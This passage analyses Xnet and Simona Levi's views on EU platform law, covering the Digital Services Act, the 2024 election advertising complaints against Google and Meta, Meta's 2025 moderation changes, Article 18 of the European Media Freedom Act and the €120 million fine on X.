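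The invented rumour about infertility and tap water shows the limits of this choice. A user who switches to a chronological feed may never see the post. But a feed without profiling can still rank posts by overall popularity, and the rumour would then spread there too. Most users will probably keep the default anyway. Unlike the model law, these rules cover the platform's design even when nobody paid for the post.

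**Systemic risk.** Articles 34 and 35 address that design more directly. At least once a year, very large platforms must assess how their services, including their recommender systems and advertising, contribute to illegal content and to harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors. They must then reduce these risks. Xnet wanted independent outsiders to carry out the assessment, but the DSA requires platforms to do it themselves and to pay for an outside audit.

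These articles are the hardest to classify by Levi's distinction. A platform could reduce the risk to an election by slowing the sharing of all posts, which changes only its product. It could also demote lawful posts it considers misleading, which affects what people can say to an audience. The law permits both, provided the platform takes freedom of expression into account.

Article 36, which the negotiators added after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, goes against Xnet's advice. It lets the Commission require very large platforms to take special measures during a serious threat to public security or public health, for up to three months with a possible extension. Xnet had argued in 2020 that its own proposals would make extraordinary measures unnecessary, and that a crisis was no reason to reduce freedom of expression.

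**Data access.** Xnet wanted platforms to publish carefully anonymised data for everybody. It distrusted special access for "trusted" researchers and cited Cambridge Analytica, a case in which an academic had collected the Facebook data. Article 40 instead gives the deepest access to researchers whom a regulator has vetted. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can use data that is already publicly accessible on the platform. Full publication would have been fairer to small groups like Xnet, but there is a good reason for vetting, because anonymised records of what people read and share can be easy to trace back to them. Platforms have been slow to comply. TeleSíntese's *X, de Elon Musk, se curva à Lei de Serviços Digitais europeia* (2026) reported in July 2026 that X had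 six months to introduce advertising transparency and wider access for researchers.

The Digital Markets Act, the sister law to the Digital Services Act, addresses Xnet's demands about market power. Xnet had complained that Apple blocked software from other sources on its phones and that Facebook prevented other social networks from connecting to its own. The act requires the largest companies to allow rival app stores and to open their messaging services, but not their social networks, to competitors.

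### Two outside judgements

EFF, an American digital rights group, found many early ideas for the DSA "quite problematic" but welcomed the final text because it kept the liability exemption and did not turn social networks and search engines into tools of censorship. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the European Parliament and the civil liberties committee's rapporteur on the bill, called the April 2022 agreement disappointing. He thought industry and governments had prevailed over users, who gained no right to use services anonymously, no way to refuse tracking through their browsers and no protection from upload filters.

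The two judgements are compatible, since EFF was relieved at what the legislators had left out and Breyer regretted it. Platforms also did fairly well. They kept their exemption, gained protection for voluntary searches and assess their own risks, but they face extensive paperwork and possible fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Xnet's demands were more successful when they asked the EU to refrain from something, such as ordering general monitoring, than when they would have cost the advertising business money. On advertising, Breyer's complaint about browsers is nearly identical to the second item on Xnet's list.

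## Levi's judgements on platforms and media rules since 2024: elections, Meta's moderation and the European Media Freedom Act

The European Parliament election of June 2024 was the first EU-wide vote under the DSA, and Xnet used it to check whether Google and Facebook obeyed the new advertising rules. Xnet announced in a headline that it "denuncia" signs of unlawful conduct by the two companies. The Spanish verb can mean either filing a formal complaint or making a public accusation. Xnet made its case against Google in an open letter and based its case against Facebook on data from volunteers.

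### The 2024 election complaint

Xnet and six other organisations sent Liberties' letter *Weaknesses in Google’s Ad Library Threaten European Election Integrity* (2024) to Google and the European Commission on 27 May. Liberties, a Berlin-based network of civil liberties groups, was monitoring political advertising in six countries.

Google's public archive of "election ads" included only those that featured a party, a national or European politician, or a referendum. It left out regional and local campaigns, and advertisements on a political issue that named no candidate. The signatories cited a Balkan Insight report on anti-immigration advertisements that the Hungarian government ran in Slovakia two days before the 2023 election. The advertisements reached almost a third of the population, but Google did not classify them as political.

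Such advertisements should still appear in the general archive that Article 39 of the DSA requires. But researchers could search Google's only by the advertiser's official name, so they could not find out who was paying for anti-immigration messages unless they already knew that name. They also could not separate advertisements on YouTube from those on Google Search.

The complaint about searching has the firmer legal basis, because Article 39 expressly requires an archive searchable by several criteria. The complaint about Google's definition relied on the new regulation on political advertising, most of which did not yet apply, and on non-binding Commission guidelines. EDMO BELUX, a research centre on disinformation in Belgium and Luxembourg, also found that Google's and Meta's definitions did not fully match the regulation.

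Xnet investigated whether parties were reaching voters on Facebook through profiles of the voters' political opinions, which Article 26 of the DSA forbids. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw. According to Xnet's *Electoral Integrity and Political Microtargeting* (2024), 89 people took part, but only 25, including 22 men, saw anything from Spanish parties or partisan pages. The sample included nobody from the centre-right or the moderate right.

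Xnet noticed that among the men in Madrid, only centrists saw advertisements from every party, and that none of its five Catalan volunteers saw one from Junts, a centre-right independence party that was advertising at the time. None of the five placed themselves in the centre or centre-right, so Junts might have been avoiding people like them, but they could also have missed its advertisements by chance. If a campaign without any ideological targeting reached one Catalan user in five, all five volunteers would miss it with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Parties may also lawfully choose an audience by age, sex or region.

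Xnet acknowledged that it would need better data to demonstrate illegal profiling. The summary of the edited version, Xnet's *Elections Monitoring 2024* (2024), is less careful and gives ideological targeting a "high probability".

Political advertisers spent €778,127 on Facebook between 16 May and election day. The governing Socialist party spent the most of any party, about €234,000 by Xnet's averages. Left-wing pages that formally belonged to no party spent more than twice that, at least 60 per cent of the total. Levi told Gaither, in *In Conversation with XNet, Spain*, that Podemos secretly ran the largest of these pages, which most people took for a neutral page of the 2011 Indignados protest movement. She offered no documents for this in the interview. Whoever ran the pages, the figures support her view that a law covering only parties would miss much of the money.

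Neither accusation seems to have led to a ruling. On 30 April, before the letter, the Commission had opened proceedings against Meta, Facebook's parent company, over deceptive advertising and political content. Xnet noted that Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, was supposed to supervise the DSA but had not yet organised itself to do so. Xnet also published an appeal to Meta to keep CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and election observers used to follow what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it in August 2024 (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*).

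In November 2024 Google announced that it would stop serving political advertisements in the EU, and Hack the DSA's *Publicités politiques* (2025) quotes its explanation that the new regulation created "operational challenges and legal uncertainties". Meta withdrew in October 2025. The result is awkward for Levi, because the regulation resembles her own proposals and both companies responded by refusing the advertisements it would have exposed. Established parties can still use television and reach their existing followers, but a new party loses a cheap way to reach people who don't already follow it. Some of the money may also move to influencers and apparently independent pages, where it is harder to trace.

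### Meta's changes to moderation

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would moderate less. Meta ended its US programme, in which outside fact-checkers had assessed misleading posts since 2016. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which are short corrections written by users. Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights group, described the notes as still limited to the United States. Meta also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, reserved automatic filters mainly for serious violations, and began to recommend more political posts.

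Two days later Xnet published Levi's reply, "No, esto no es libertad de expresión" (No, this is not freedom of expression), about Zuckerberg, moderation and Trumpism. The title fits the distinction she has drawn since 2018. Freedom of expression belongs to the people who write posts, whereas Zuckerberg was deciding how to run a product that sells their attention to advertisers. He also kept control over which posts reach a large audience. Oliver Llorente (2025) likewise observed in *Meta y la libertad de expresión* that Meta wanted to be less of an arbiter of truth while its algorithms kept their power.

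Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, objected for similar reasons. She said in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Leaked Meta Training Materials Show Disparaging Remarks as now Acceptable Content* that the changes were "not in any way pure 'freedom of expression'".

Levi's title goes too far, though, as a verdict on the whole announcement. Some of the changes let people say more, and Xnet had wanted something similar when it complained to the Commission in 2020 about the deletion of photojournalists' pictures. Meta admitted to the same kind of error when its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. People whose lawful posts now stay online have gained some freedom, even if Zuckerberg acted to please the incoming American president.

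Levi's argument is stronger on fact-checking. A fact-checker's label gives readers more information without deleting the post. Meta also showed posts rated false to fewer people, so ending the programme restored some of their reach, but Meta supplies that reach as part of its business and nobody has a right to it. Community Notes might appeal to Levi, who wants the public to have tools for checking information. But a note appears only after contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful, and by then the post may have finished spreading.

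### The European Media Freedom Act

In September 2025, Levi called the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), the EU's regulation on media independence and ownership, only partially good news (Levi, 2025, *The Business of Disinformation and the Law (1)*).

She welcomed two parts of the European Media Freedom Act. The first requires media outlets to disclose who owns them, which matters to Xnet because its election report had listed the banks with stakes in Spanish newspaper groups, including Santander, which had a stake in the publisher of El País. The second limits governments' power to force journalists to reveal their sources or to put spyware on their devices. She could also have welcomed a third, which requires public authorities to publish what they spend on advertising in each outlet. The #FakeYou researchers had long suspected that this money buys favourable coverage.

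The European Media Freedom Act entered into force on 7 May 2024, not on 8 August 2025 as Levi wrote. Most of it began to apply in August 2025. She also misdates the DSA, a 2022 law, as "2024".

Her main objection is to Article 18, which she calls a "Media Exemption". She argues that any actor can declare itself a media provider, whatever its journalistic standards, and so get "visibility privileges" that equally reliable sources lack.

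The article is stricter than that. An outlet that wants protection on a very large platform must declare that it:

- is a media service provider and publishes the required information about its owners;
- is editorially independent of governments, political parties and non-EU states;
- answers to a regulator or to a widely recognised system of self-regulation;
- does not publish AI-generated material without human review.

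The platform publishes most of this declaration and can reject it. If the platform reasonably doubts that anyone oversees the outlet, it must ask the regulator or the self-regulatory body to confirm.

An outlet whose declaration is accepted mainly gains time. Before the platform suspends or demotes the outlet's content for breaking the platform's own terms, it must explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. The platform can then go ahead. Article 18 does not improve an outlet's place in the feed. It also does not cover illegal content, or action that a platform takes under the DSA to protect minors or reduce systemic risks.

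Levi is right that outlets start the process by vouching for themselves and that nobody tests the accuracy of their reporting. But a propaganda site that answers to no regulator or press council does not qualify, and "visibility privileges" overstates the benefit, which is a day's delay. Still, a day can be long enough for a false story to reach most of its readers.

Publishers and broadcasters had asked for stronger protection, arguing that editors already answer to courts and press councils for what they publish, and that an American company should not overrule them by applying its terms of service. News also loses its value quickly, so an appeal that succeeds a week later is of little use to a newspaper. Levi makes much the same argument against the over-removal of ordinary people's posts, and it applies at least as well to journalists' work.

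Even so, Article 18 reverses her scheme. The 2020 model law would make professional publishers verify and label what they publish and place no new duties on private users, whereas Article 18 gives professional publishers more protection than private users. For example, if the invented rumour that a city's tap water causes infertility breaks a platform's terms, the platform can demote a private user's post immediately and explain afterwards, but it must give a newspaper 24 hours to reply. The platform could avoid the wait by treating the rumour as a systemic risk to public health, which weakens the newspaper's protection.

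People who check their facts without pay have the best reason to complain. EU law treats a media service as an economic activity, so a volunteer who investigates her town council probably cannot make the declaration, however careful she is. For professionals, Article 18 is at least compatible with part of Levi's programme, because it makes protection depend on disclosure and outside oversight. Legislators could add a duty to verify facts to these conditions.

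### The Spanish bill

Levi urged Spain's political parties to use a bill on digital services and the media to correct these faults. The bill, which would adapt Spanish law to both the DSA and the EMFA, had been approved by the cabinet on 29 July 2025, a CNMC official told the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament. It could not have done everything she wanted, because Article 18 is in an EU regulation that applies directly, and a national parliament cannot remove the protection it gives.

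On 5 October 2026 Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister, called an early election for 29 November. Dissolving parliament ends the government bills it has not finished. El Plural's *La herencia recibida del 29-N* (2026) counted 14 initiatives that survived: two reforms of regional statutes, five proposals from regional parliaments and seven from citizens. The digital services bill therefore appears to have lapsed, and the government would have to reintroduce it in the new parliament. The EU regulations apply in Spain in the meantime, but enforcement suffers. The Commission had already decided in May 2025 to take Spain to the Court of Justice for failing to give the CNMC the powers it needs under the DSA.

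### Is the DSA censorship?

Levi complained that the media exemption contradicted "the progress achieved" with the DSA. Many American politicians and Elon Musk, the owner of X, instead call the law censorship. The dispute grew worse on 5 December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The day before, Vice President JD Vance had written that the EU was about to fine X for "not engaging in censorship". Later that month the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

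The Commission based the fine on three infringements, which the European Commission (2024) had already set out in its preliminary findings:

- X sold its blue "verified" tick to anyone who paid, without properly checking who they were, and so misled users about which accounts to trust.
- Its advertising archive omitted important information, such as who had paid, and was slow and difficult to use.
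- It obstructed researchers who wanted to study public data.

X could fix all of this without deleting any posts. Levi's distinction therefore answers the charge of censorship in this decision's case, because the Commission was regulating what X sells and the records it keeps. The tick is a particularly good example for her, since customers were paying to look more credible than they were.

X challenged the fine before the EU's General Court in February 2026. Such cases often take two years or more, and bringing one does not suspend the duty to comply.

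Critics of the DSA have better evidence in a letter that Breton published in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton reminded Musk of his duties under the DSA and warned about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said afterwards that Breton had not agreed the letter with its president. Breton ordered nothing, but a company that the Commission can fine has reason to pay attention to it. The Commission's investigation of how X handles illegal content and disinformation was also still open when it imposed the fine.

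Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) make a more careful version of this criticism in *Are Risks the New Rights?*, arguing that the duties on systemic risk let regulators influence lawful speech indirectly. The law requires very large platforms to reduce harm to elections or public health but does not define how much reduction is enough, which the Commission judges later. A cautious platform will demote lawful posts that might displease the regulator, for the same reason that a host deletes posts of doubtful legality. People whose posts were demoted would find it hard to challenge the state in court, because no official ordered the demotion.

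The DSA does contain safeguards. Platforms must take freedom of expression into account, and they can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. But the platform decides whether to sue, not the users whose posts lose their audience, and it may find it cheaper to comply.

Levi's distinction does not resolve this objection. Her principle allows the law to regulate the recommender system as part of the platform's business, but changing what it recommends also changes whose opinions people see. She could meet the objection by accepting only duties that apply regardless of what a post says. Xnet moved in this direction in November 2026, when it criticised the EU's draft Digital Fairness Act. The draft would make companies offer a switch for features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, whereas Xnet wants these features off by default for everyone. Xnet also complains that the draft leaves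 out the recommender algorithms that keep people watching. A rule against endless scrolling treats a government's supporters and opponents alike, whereas the DSA's duty to reduce harm to "civic discourse" requires somebody to decide which lawful posts are doing the harm.
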